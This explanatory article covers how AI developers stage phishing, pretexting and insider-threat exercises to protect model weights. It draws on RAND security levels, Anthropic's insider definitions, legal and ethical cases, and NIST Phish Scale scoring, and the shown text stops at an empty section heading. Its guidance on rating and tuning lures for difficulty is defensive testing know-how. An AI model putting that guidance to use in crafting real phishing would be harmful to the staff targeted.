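# How AI developers test staff resistance to social engineering and insider threats to model weights

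## Model weights, the staff who can reach them, and the attackers who target staff

AI developers keep the weights of their most capable models on guarded servers. To steal a copy, an attacker can target the software, but can also send an engineer to a fake login page, bribe a researcher, or get an accomplice hired. Developers can stage such attempts under controlled conditions to test how staff respond and whether the safeguards around them work. Developers publish little about the results, and most of the available measurements come from field studies in other organisations, so it matters which kind of evidence supports each claim.

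### Weights, and why a stolen copy escapes the safeguards

Model weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model. A large model has billions of them, and together they determine what it produces for a given input. They are the product of a developer's spending on chips, data and research. In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND, an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

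A thief who runs a stolen model on other machines avoids the developer's safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that check requests and answers, monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards, and staff who ban accounts. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, acknowledges in a footnote that further training would probably remove safeguards easily. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, already have this problem. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

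Anthropic is particularly worried that someone could use a stolen model for a long time without being monitored. Most of the ways a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon involve repeated exchanges over a long period. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a rival state that stole weights could wipe out what may be years of a country's technological advantage.

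### Who can reach the weights

Researchers who train or adapt a model work with its weights, as do the infrastructure engineers who run the storage and computing clusters. The developer can partly control how many people have this access. RAND observed that most work does not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can put a restricted interface between staff and the weights. Different people work in each of the five settings in which RAND said weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service for customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

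A larger group of staff does not open the weights file but can help someone else reach it. An IT help desk typically resets passwords and registers replacement login devices, so a caller who convincingly poses as a researcher may obtain that person's account without speaking to them. Engineers who maintain the login system or the code that controls access to the weights can change the access rules. Under two-party control, which Anthropic applies, a second person must approve access to weights at the time of the request. An attacker who controls one account must therefore also persuade a colleague to approve the request, which makes the colleague a target.

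Contractors and cloud providers may hold some of the same powers. Anthropic lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the threats it considered, and it requires third-party partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders. Still, a test of only the developer's employees doesn't show how a cloud provider's administrators would respond.

### Three human routes, and why each needs its own test

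Social engineering is getting a person to give access, information or help by deceiving or pressuring them. An employee who means no harm may enter her password on a page that looks like the company's, or read a login code to someone who claims to be from IT, and the attacker can then act in her name. These attacks rely on a quick judgement by an ordinary member of staff, and a developer can test that judgement by staging similar situations. Phishing messages try to trick the reader into revealing a password or other sensitive data, and a phishing simulation sends staff a harmless imitation of one. The message and the story in it are called the lure. In a call, meeting or visit, the tester uses a pretext, which is a false identity with a reason for asking.

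Testers describe the outcome of a simulation with three rates. The click rate is the share of people sent a lure who follow its link. The submission rate is the share who then enter credentials, run a file or approve a request, and the reporting rate is the share who report the lure to the security team. The harm a submission does depends on the login system. Phishing-resistant authentication binds the login to the genuine site, usually through a hardware key, so a fake page cannot reuse it.

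These rates are of little use for judging the risk from an employee who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail, because he acts knowingly and may be good at spotting lures. A developer can instead test the safeguards around him. A tester with the access of a particular role tries to copy the weights, or a harmless stand-in for them, and records what stops the attempt and who notices. One such safeguard is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) run to terabytes, so a low enough cap should make theft slow, whoever attempts it.

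RAND uses the term "candidate placement" for a person joining a developer in order to steal from it. A test for this threat has to include hiring, the developer's first defence, and check whether interviews and background checks would catch a false identity and how soon a newcomer gains access worth having. Once inside, the planted employee can do whatever a recruited colleague in the same post can do, so the same exercises apply. However, the security team has no earlier period of honest work with which to compare the planted employee's behaviour.

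The term "insider threat" covers all of these people. It is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it by choice, under pressure or because they were deceived. An attacker who controls a deceived employee's account has that employee's permissions, and RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. An exercise that starts from a compromised account can therefore test defenses against both, without first having to trick an employee.

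### RAND's attack vectors, attacker capacities and security levels

RAND's researchers studied these routes alongside the other ways of stealing weights. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They looked for a real attack that had used each vector. If they found none, they kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

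The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the primary security system
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

Social engineering is listed under compromised credentials, next to password cracking, presumably because it most often yields a login. Bribes, extortion and candidate placement are listed under human intelligence. A security team that divides its work this way may assign phishing to one group and bribery to another, although the same attacker can try both on the same engineer.

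With the experts' help, RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for the likelihood that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace defences. An operation succeeded only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a company device with no useful permissions did not count. The same rule is worth applying to click rates, because a click by someone with no path to the weights matters much less than a click by an approver.

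The scores differ by operational capacity, which ranks attacks from OC1 to OC5 by the resources and skill behind them. A system at one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, can probably withstand attacks at the corresponding OC level.

| Security level | Operations it should withstand | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
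| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Rare, highly resourced operations by states |

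RAND's threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND left them out at SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a developer can meet SL2 without considering what a dishonest engineer could do. SL2 does include security training, drills for non-compliant employees and external reviews. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and red-teaming that covers insiders. A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on an organisation, with a defined goal, that most defenders do not know about. The few people inside the organisation who do know, called exercise controllers, can stop it.

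SL3 also covers the most mixed group of attackers of any level. RAND put disgruntled employees and criminal hacking groups together because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but it acknowledged that the measures overlap only in part. Evidence that a developer can keep out a criminal hacking group is therefore not enough to show that it could stop a disgruntled employee.

All of this rests on expert judgement rather than trials. The experts' opinions varied widely on human intelligence but little on compromised credentials, the category that includes social engineering. They came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND offered the levels as a starting point and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, but people now use them to grade companies. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*,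 the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Protection against insiders begins at that level. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. The company activated the standard, one step in a series of increasingly strict protections, in May 2025. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to these systems. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. The definitions don't consider skill or motive, so a trained spy working on the help desk would count as a basic insider if they had no right to request access.

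ASL-3 covered basic insiders, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic said it excluded those state programmes because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is plausible for a government with its own weapons laboratories, but it fits poorly for a researcher with access, who could publish the weights or sell them to people whom the model would help a great deal.

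The exclusion matters for anyone who tests or judges a developer, because the most valuable employee for an attacker to recruit is one who can request the weights. A developer could satisfy ASL-3 without showing that such an employee would fail to steal them. Two-party control and egress limits hinder sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic did not claim under ASL-3 that they would be enough. ASL-3 also differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which included disgruntled employees without exempting those who work with the weights. The gap seems to have persisted. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the company's security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers.

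### The record of actual theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. The Financial Times story concerned exposure to theft. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had "no indications" that an engineer charged in October with hiding a recording device in its offices had taken weights.

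RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts about Meta and Mistral. Someone the developer gave the weights to can leak them without any break-in, which may be why the two counts differ.

Distillation is the training of a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which requires no access to the weights. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models this way. These attempts use customer accounts and need no help from staff, so the tests described here do not apply to them.

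The lack of documented thefts of model weights may not mean that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may notice nothing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of cases also makes exercises harder to design, because testers have to base their scenarios on attacks on other companies and other secrets.

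## Deciding what to test, on whom, and with whose permission

An outsider usually needs several steps to copy the weights, and some of them succeed only if an employee makes a wrong decision. Anthropic grouped the six attack vectors it considered for ASL-3 by phase. Attacks on employees' devices, suppliers, offices and cloud services give the attacker initial access, privilege escalation gains permissions that an account did not start with, and exfiltration takes the data out. When testing staff, it helps to add the first contact with an employee and the approval of a request for weights, because both steps depend on an employee's decision.

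### From first contact to a copied file

| Step | Who decides | A question a test can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: the attacker finds and reaches a useful person | Researcher, recruiter, receptionist | Will a researcher tell a stranger which colleagues approve access to weights? |
| Foothold: the attacker gains a first account or device | Any employee, help desk | Will the help desk reset a login for a caller who fails identity checks? |
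| Wider access: the attacker gains more permissions | Owner of a restricted system, code reviewer | Will the owner add a colleague whose manager has not confirmed the request? |
| Approval: the attacker requests the weights | Second person under two-party control | Will an approver grant a request that cites a project that has ended? |
| Copying out: the attacker moves the file | Security analyst on call | Will the analyst stop an unusual transfer, or accept a caller's excuse for it? |

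The questions are narrow so that testers can observe the answers, such as whether a help desk resets the login or refuses. Whether "staff are resistant to social engineering" is too broad a question to answer by observation.

The answer should also affect what the attacker can do next. Anthropic blocks programs on its laptops that are not on an approved list. At a company that does this, an employee who tries to open a tester's malicious file has made a mistake, but the attacker may have gained nothing. Testers can find better questions by looking at two-party control. Anthropic requires a second person's approval, a login with a physical security key and a written justification, and the permission expires after a limited period. A stolen password is not enough, so an attacker might ask the help desk to register a new key, and a tester should try that too.

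The request that reaches the approver needs a flaw that the approver could find by checking. Otherwise, an approver who grants it has followed the rules, and the fault is in the procedure.

One alert employee at the start can end an exercise before it reaches the approvers. To avoid this, the controllers can give the tester an ordinary account and continue from there.

### Whom to test, and how much to tell them

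A company-wide test produces a large sample but little evidence about a small group. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 randomly chosen employees of a Swiss company with around 60,000 staff, from logistics workers to managers. This sample suited their questions about training. But at a developer where 40 people can request access to weights, a random sample of the same proportion would include about three of them.

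It makes more sense to test all 40, along with the help desk and the engineers who can change access rules. Even a low failure rate in this group would be worrying. If each of the 40 independently had a one-in-twenty chance of falling for a lure, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. At one in a hundred, the chance is still about a third. The test should therefore continue past the first mistake to see whether anyone catches it. A focused test also has drawbacks. The 40 may discuss the test with each other or feel under suspicion, and the list of their names would be useful to a real attacker.

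Staff can know that tests happen without knowing when, as in Lain and colleagues' study and *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), another large field study. Lain and colleagues also suggest announced drills, in which a message identifies itself as a test and asks the reader to do something, such as report it. A drill shows whether people know how to report, but not whether they would notice a real attack while busy. The method in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) has the same limit. People who had consented judged how convincing AI-written phishing messages were, and the messages drew on their jobs and colleagues but never reached a real inbox. If approvers don't know the procedure, a surprise test will mostly reveal that, so it seems sensible to start with a drill.

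The plan also has to specify what kind of attacker the testers will imitate. A tester might use public information and a few days' work to imitate an opportunist, rated OC2 on the RAND scale of Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Imitating a criminal group or industrial spy, rated OC3, could take weeks of preparation, and passing the easier test doesn't show that a developer would pass the harder one. Testers can't ethically threaten an engineer's relatives, as a state might, so they have to start with the access that such a threat would give an attacker.

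The plan should also name the asset being protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some research secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Egress limits don't prevent such leaks, so a good test result for weights does not show that the ideas behind the model are safe.

### Success, failure and stopping rules

Before testing begins, the developer should write down which results count as success or failure. Otherwise a security team can call almost any result encouraging. For the help desk, success might mean that staff refuse every caller who fails the checks and report at least one of the calls. A single credential reset for such a caller would be a failure, because a real attacker needs only one. The plan should class an attempt as inconclusive if it shows nothing about staff, for example because a mail filter blocked the phishing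 email.

To protect people and systems, testers should stop if they are about to touch real weights instead of the stand-in, if a real attack begins, if someone becomes distressed or is in danger, if the exercise draws in an outsider, or if guards or police respond. Each tester needs to keep a timestamped log, because people will later disagree about what happened.

### The Iowa arrests, and who has to sign

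Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test its security. In September 2019 two Coalfire employees, De Mercurio and Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse after midnight and set off an alarm. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say they kept testing while they waited for a response. They say six officers then checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go, but the sheriff arrived, accused them of burglary and had them jailed. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that the charges were reduced to misdemeanours and then dropped. The two reached a $600,000 settlement in January 2026, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* by their lawyer, Diaz (2026).

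Coalfire's testers had a contract, but their client did not control the whole building. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), an official summary of a hearing on the case, records that the sheriff's office provided security for the courthouse, that other county offices shared it, and that nobody had told the county about a test. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract, and no court lawyer reviewed it. The contract allowed lockpicking but required the client's approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for that approval.

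De Mercurio and Wynn maintain that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Coalfire and the court administration acknowledged in a joint statement, carried by the local broadcaster KJAN (2019), that they had interpreted the scope differently. Associated Press (2019) reports that an outside law firm investigating for the courts found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision but no ill intent, and that the firm thought the greatest problem was the failure to consider the counties. The state's chief justice then banned physical break-ins and out-of-hours entry by testers. He also required a lawyer to review every contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

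An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. It may rent its offices, use another company's guards and keep weights in a cloud provider's data centre, and it cannot authorise a test on behalf of the landlord, the guard company or the cloud provider. Each must agree in writing to any part of the test that involves its property or staff. Diaz says the Iowa test was meant to stay secret from law enforcement so that the results would be valid. A developer can keep most of that benefit by telling one senior person at the guard company, who stays silent unless the guards respond.

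The security chief should not be the only person inside the company to sign off on a test, because the test is partly an assessment of the security chief's own work. Lain and colleagues worked with the security chief and the data protection officer of the company they studied, and had approval from their university's ethics board. The chief executive and general counsel should also sign off on any test that reaches the weights.

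The exercise needs only a few controllers, and at least one has to be reachable whenever testers are active. They should hold a list of the testers' phone numbers, accounts and planned actions, so they can quickly tell the exercise from a simultaneous real attack. It also helps if some controllers come from outside the security team. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study in a large organisation, describes a "trusted agents committee" that meets before phishing campaigns to reduce their psychological impact.

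### What the law can require

Testing staff or systems without authorisation can be a crime. Liability under both the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act depends on whether a person had authority to access a system. But an employer can't authorise everything. Posing as a police officer, for example, can be an offence even if the contract allows it.

Laws on recording test calls vary by jurisdiction. US federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation without the others' consent, but California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Germany makes it a crime to secretly record private speech. In the UK, a recording of an identifiable employee falls under data protection law. Testers can avoid many of these restrictions by taking written notes instead.

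Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an employer needs a lawful basis for collecting results about individuals, and must first carry out an impact assessment if the risk to them is likely to be high. Consent is a weak basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so companies tend to rely on their legitimate interest in security. EU countries add their own employment rules. In Germany, a works council, if staff have elected one, has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, although California gives employees of larger companies rights over their data, and federal labour law restricts employer surveillance of union activity. An employer that dismisses someone over a failed test may have to defend the decision before a tribunal or court. Because these rules change,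 a lawyer in each country should check the plan.

### Two lures that led to apologies

In December 2020, the domain registrar GoDaddy emailed employees offering a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in their details by that Friday. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) reports that two days later the security chief told the roughly 500 people who had clicked that they had failed a phishing test and must retake training. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of staff that year. In an apology carried by NDTV, a spokesman said the test "mimicked real attempts in play today" but that GoDaddy needed to be more sensitive. The newspaper group Tribune Publishing had apologised that September for a similar test that offered false bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

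In August 2024 the information security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested staff with a simulated phishing email containing a false emergency notice about an Ebola case on campus. The health centre had to publish a correction the same day (UC Santa Cruz, *Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024). According to Lookout Santa Cruz, the university's security chief apologised for causing "unnecessary panic" and potentially undermining trust in public health messages. Hughey (2024), a senior university official, wrote in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the team had based the simulation on a real incident.

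Both organisations had to apologise, even though they could say that their lures were realistic. People care about a bonus or an outbreak for reasons unrelated to security, and they normally trust their employer to tell them about it. For the same reason, a developer should rule out lures about pay, redundancy, health, family members and immigration status. A fake letter about immigration status could distress an engineer whose visa depends on the company. Personal email and social media accounts should also be off limits, since the employer has no right to authorise an attack on them.

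### The dispute over deceiving staff

Critics object that deception makes employees distrust their employer and may discourage them from reporting. *Phishing in Organizations* acknowledges that such experiments can waste time and create distrust. At Santa Cruz, the public health researcher Alicia Riley recognised the Ebola message as phishing and reported it, as the security team wanted. The reply began with "Good news", and she was angry, wondering what kind of "sick joke" this was. But one person's anger doesn't show that reporting fell, and the published accounts of the GoDaddy and Santa Cruz tests include no reporting rates from before and after.

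Employees interviewed for Lain and colleagues' study were more favourable. Most of the 25 accepted the tests, and some were relieved to have made their mistake in a test. They were volunteers from about 200 people invited, at a company that had run tests for years, so the result may not apply to a developer that is just starting. Some had also come to believe that nearly all the phishing they saw at work was a test, and took it less seriously.

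Defenders of testing reply that attackers will deceive staff whether or not the employer does. UC Santa Cruz, for example, has warned its community that real phishing compromised more than 300 accounts in a few weeks. This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't justify every lure, because employees who expect no honesty from criminals still have to rely on their employer's messages after the test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Lessons Learned from GoDaddy's Email Phishing Simulation Debacle* adds that employees should not be responsible for stopping every threat. If a technical control can stop an attack, proving that people fall for it may be unnecessary.

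*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) proposes conditions for deception in security research that employers can also apply. The value of the study has to justify the deception, and bystanders should suffer little or no harm. The Ebola notice fails the second condition because the health centre had to correct a false alarm and, as the security chief admitted, the notice spread harmful misinformation about South Africa.

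A phishing test can compromise staff privacy even when its results are anonymous. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its phishing tests too easy and trains a language model on staff correspondence to write better ones. The university records only anonymous statistics, but it has already used everyone's email to prepare the test.

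Several choices reduce the harm with few drawbacks. The company in Lain and colleagues' study did not record what people typed into the fake login page, so nobody's password was at risk, although the researchers could not tell real passwords from invented ones and may have overcounted failures. The researchers received the data under random identifiers, explained the study afterwards and gave participants 60 days to withdraw, which 14 did. Pseudonyms protect less in a group of 40, where a job title and an office may identify someone, so a developer should also limit who sees the individual records. Testers can often test a procedure instead of a person, and people have less reason to hide a mistake if the developer promises not to punish anyone for failing.

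### A one-page scope for a fictional developer

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer with 1,500 staff in San Francisco, London and Berlin. Forty staff can request access to weights, and eight of those also approve requests. All staff log in with security keys. Twelve people work on the help desk. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Item | What Larkfield decides |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether an outsider can take over the account of one of the 40 and get a request for weights approved |
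| Attacker | OC3 criminal group or industrial spy; public information, four weeks' preparation, no inside help |
| Questions | Will the help desk register a new key for a caller who fails identity checks? Will an approver grant a request that cites a closed project? How soon does someone report a phishing email? Will the analyst on call stop the transfer of a stand-in file? |
| People tested | Help desk: six calls. Approvers: four requests from an account that the controllers supply. Phishing: all 1,500, with separate totals for the 40. Analyst on call: one transfer |
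| Notice | All staff know that tests happen, but not when |
| Success | The help desk and approvers refuse every attempt; someone reports the email within 30 minutes; the analyst stops the transfer before 1% of the file leaves |
| Failure | One new key, one approval, or a missed time or transfer limit |
| Inconclusive | A filter blocks the email, or a fault ends a call |
| Stop if | A real attack begins; someone is distressed or in danger; guards or police respond; an outsider gets drawn in; a tester is about to reach real weights or customer data |
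| Off limits | Families, health, pay, redundancy, immigration status, union activity, personal accounts and devices |
| Controllers | Deputy security chief, an infrastructure manager outside the 40, an employment lawyer and a personnel manager; one always on call |
| Signatures | Chief executive, general counsel, security chief and data protection officer; the cloud provider for its systems; the Berlin works council agrees to the rules beforehand |
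| Records | Timed written notes, no audio, no passwords; only the testers and controllers see names, which they delete after 90 days |
| Afterwards | Explanation to staff within two days of the last test; no discipline for failing; 30 days to have individual data removed |

Larkfield leaves physical entry out of the test, so it doesn't need its landlord's agreement. It also leaves out bribery and fake recruitment offers, which need different safeguards. The six help-desk calls can reveal a serious weakness, but six refusals would be little evidence of safety. A help desk that gave in to one caller in five would still refuse all six about a quarter of the time.

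## Designing a phishing simulation

Larkfield plans to send a phishing email to all 1,500 staff and total the results separately for the 40 who can request access to weights. Its testers still have to choose who receives which lure, how hard it is to spot, how and when it arrives, what a click leads to and what to record. A careless choice on any of these can make the click rate a poor measure of how staff behave.

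### Population and random assignment

To compare two lures, testers usually assign people to them at random so that the two groups are otherwise alike. If engineers received one lure and finance staff another, a difference in clicks could come from the lure or from the department.

A developer can also use random assignment to test several measures in one simulation. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* randomly divided 14,733 employees into 12 groups of about 1,230, one for each combination of three warning settings (none, short or detailed), a training page or no training page after a mistake, and two ways of giving feedback on reports. Each employee therefore counted in all three comparisons.

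The testers should draw separately among the 40, the help desk and everyone else, because a single draw across Larkfield's 1,500 staff could easily put 25 of the 40 in one group and 15 in the other. They should also draw separately among new starters. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year and found that, during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the failures. If testers don't count new starters separately, a month of heavy recruitment can look like a general decline in vigilance.

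The results must exclude anyone who knows what the lure will be. At Larkfield, that means the testers and controllers. The rest of the security team is included because an attacker would want access to their accounts.

### Rating a lure with the NIST Phish Scale

A click rate of 3% is encouraging if the phishing email was hard to spot, but worrying if it was full of spelling mistakes. The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates how difficult a phishing email is for people to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the procedure, which combines a count of the email's features with a score for how well its story fits the recipients' work.

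These features, called cues, may alert readers or tempt them to click. The guide lists 23 cues in five types: errors, technical indicators, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics. The rater counts every instance, so five misspellings are five cues. Up to 8 cues count as "few", 9 to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many". An email with many cues gives the reader more chances to notice something wrong, so it rates as easier to detect.

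The fit with the recipients' work is called premise alignment. Someone who knows that work gives each of five elements an even score from 0 (not applicable) to 8 (extremely applicable):

1. The email imitates a workplace process.
2. The story is relevant to the recipients' jobs.
3. It matches current events inside or outside the workplace.
4. Recipients would worry about the consequences of not clicking.
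5. Recipients have had training or warnings that would help them detect this story.

The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, because training makes detection easier. It can run from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The rater then looks up the overall difficulty:

| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
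|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15+) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Under this method, imitating a work process adds a cue, which makes an email rate as easier to detect, but also raises premise alignment, which makes it rate as harder. One extra misspelling can move an email from "few" to "some" cues. It is sensible to have two people rate each lure separately and discuss any differences. In a conference poster, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) described the scale as in the early stages of development, with its wider use still to be evaluated. A company also needs a licence because, according to NIST, only academic use is free.

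### Two lures for Larkfield

Larkfield's testers consider two lures. The first is a clumsy parcel notice from a courier, which would go to all staff. The second warns that a time-limited permission is about to expire and appears to come from the system that handles requests for weights. It would go only to the 40. The scores below are illustrative.

| | Parcel notice, all 1,500 | Access notice, the 40 |
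|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 misspellings | 0 |
| Technical indicators | 4: mismatched sender, two links that hide their address, one lookalike domain | 3: lookalike domain in the sender's address and in the link, one link that hides its address |
| Visual presentation | 2: no logo, poor layout | 0 |
| Language and content | 5: two deadlines, a threat to return the parcel, generic greeting, no contact details | 1 deadline |
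| Common tactics | 2: business process, well-known company | 2: work process, internal authority |
| **Total cues** | **16 (many)** | **6 (few)** |
| Workplace process | 2 | 8 |
| Relevance to the job | 2 | 8 |
| Current events | 2 | 4 |
| Worry about not clicking | 2 | 6 |
| Training, subtracted | 6 | 2 |
| **Premise alignment** | **2 (weak)** | **24 (strong)** |
| **Difficulty** | **Least difficult** | **Very difficult** |

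An email's difficulty depends on its audience as well as its text. If Larkfield sent the access notice to everyone, most recipients would have no permission to lose. Dawkins and Jacobs recommend a medium relevance score when a story fits only part of the audience. With scores of 2, 4, 2 and 2, minus 2 for training, alignment falls to 8, and the same email becomes only moderately difficult.

If the 40 received only the access notice and everyone else received only the parcel notice, Larkfield could not tell whether a difference in results came from the people or the lure. The 40 should therefore receive both notices, some weeks apart and in random order.

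### What happened to 13,000 simulated emails

Tóth and colleagues studied which lures work on employees. From January to December 2024, the holding company sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails, based on 31 templates, to over 1,300 people randomly divided into 30 groups. Each person was due to receive one email a month, up to ten in the year, and never the same template twice. Employees failed if they clicked a malicious link, downloaded a file or submitted information, so the failure rate combines all three actions. Anyone who failed had to complete a short training course.

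Overall, 5.1% of the emails led to a failure, but the templates differed widely:

| Template | Groups that received it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of the recipient in Jira, a project-tracking tool | 2 | 36.0% |
| Update of personal information for HR | 23 | 10.8% |
| Quick approval or follow-up to a call | 20 | 10.6% |
| Free company merchandise | 8 | 10.3% |
| Password reset | 18 | 6.2% |
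| Unusual sign-in | 12 | 2.9% |
| Google Drive file awaiting approval | 24 | 1.8% |
| Request for assistance | 13 | 0.8% |
| Personal data found on the dark web | 2 | 0.0% |

The top figure of 36% calls for caution because, with about 43 people in a group, it is based on fewer than 90 recipients. Timing may also have affected the ranking, because the overall failure rate was 8.5% in January and 2.8% in August. A template sent mostly in January would look more persuasive than it was.

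The researchers also calculated the correlation between each email feature and failure, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.070 for appeals to helpfulness, 0.060 for an apparently internal sender and 0.046 for personal details. Urgency and authority had no meaningful relationship with failure, perhaps because staff had learned to expect them.

These correlations look tiny, partly because failures were rare. If half the emails had appeared internal, a correlation of 0.060 would correspond to failure rates of about 6.4% for those emails and 3.8% for the rest, which is a large difference in practice. The paper gives a relative increase of only about 15% for the most effective combination of features. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlations, so a designer shouldn't rely on it.

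The results support the Phish Scale's emphasis on how well the story fits the workplace, but give less support to treating deadlines as a sign that an email is easy to detect. However, the internal-looking templates also differed from the others in subject and wording. Larkfield could measure the effect of a single feature, such as whether the sender appears to be internal, by writing two versions of one lure that differ only in that feature and assigning them at random.

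### Channel and timing

The large field studies used email, so their rates may not carry over to other channels. Staff at an AI developer also act on chat messages, texts, calendar invitations and notices from the site that hosts their code. Each channel changes what the test measures:

- **Chat:** A message from an account inside the company tests how people respond when an attacker has taken over a colleague's account.
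- **Text message:** The recipient sees little of the sender or the link's real address. Larkfield can use only company phones, because its plan rules out personal devices.
- **Code-hosting notice:** Testers can imitate the notice by email, or mention someone in a repository that Larkfield controls, which produces a genuine notice with a misleading request. They should check the host's terms before doing this.
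- **Calendar invitation:** Some calendar software adds invitations automatically, so a reminder may prompt a click days after the recipient deleted the email. Testers have to withdraw the invitation afterwards.

The channel also needs an easy way to report a suspicious message. If the company's email has a reporting button but its chat doesn't, a lower reporting rate in chat may only reflect the missing button.

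When to send the emails depends on what the test is meant to measure. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees received the lures in random order and at random intervals, which kept the season and the order from skewing the comparison between lures. Larkfield wants to know how soon someone reports an email, and a real mass campaign may reach everyone at once, so all copies of its parcel notice should go out within a few minutes. The access notice can go to the 40 recipients at random times over two weeks, which makes it harder for one person's warning to spoil the whole test.

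Holidays can make staff look more careful than they are. About a quarter of the employees in Tóth and colleagues' study were on leave in any summer week, and many summer emails went unread until people returned. The hour of the day could matter too, but the paper is inconsistent about whether emails went out only during working hours. Testers should log the exact time of every message.

### Landing page, records and debrief

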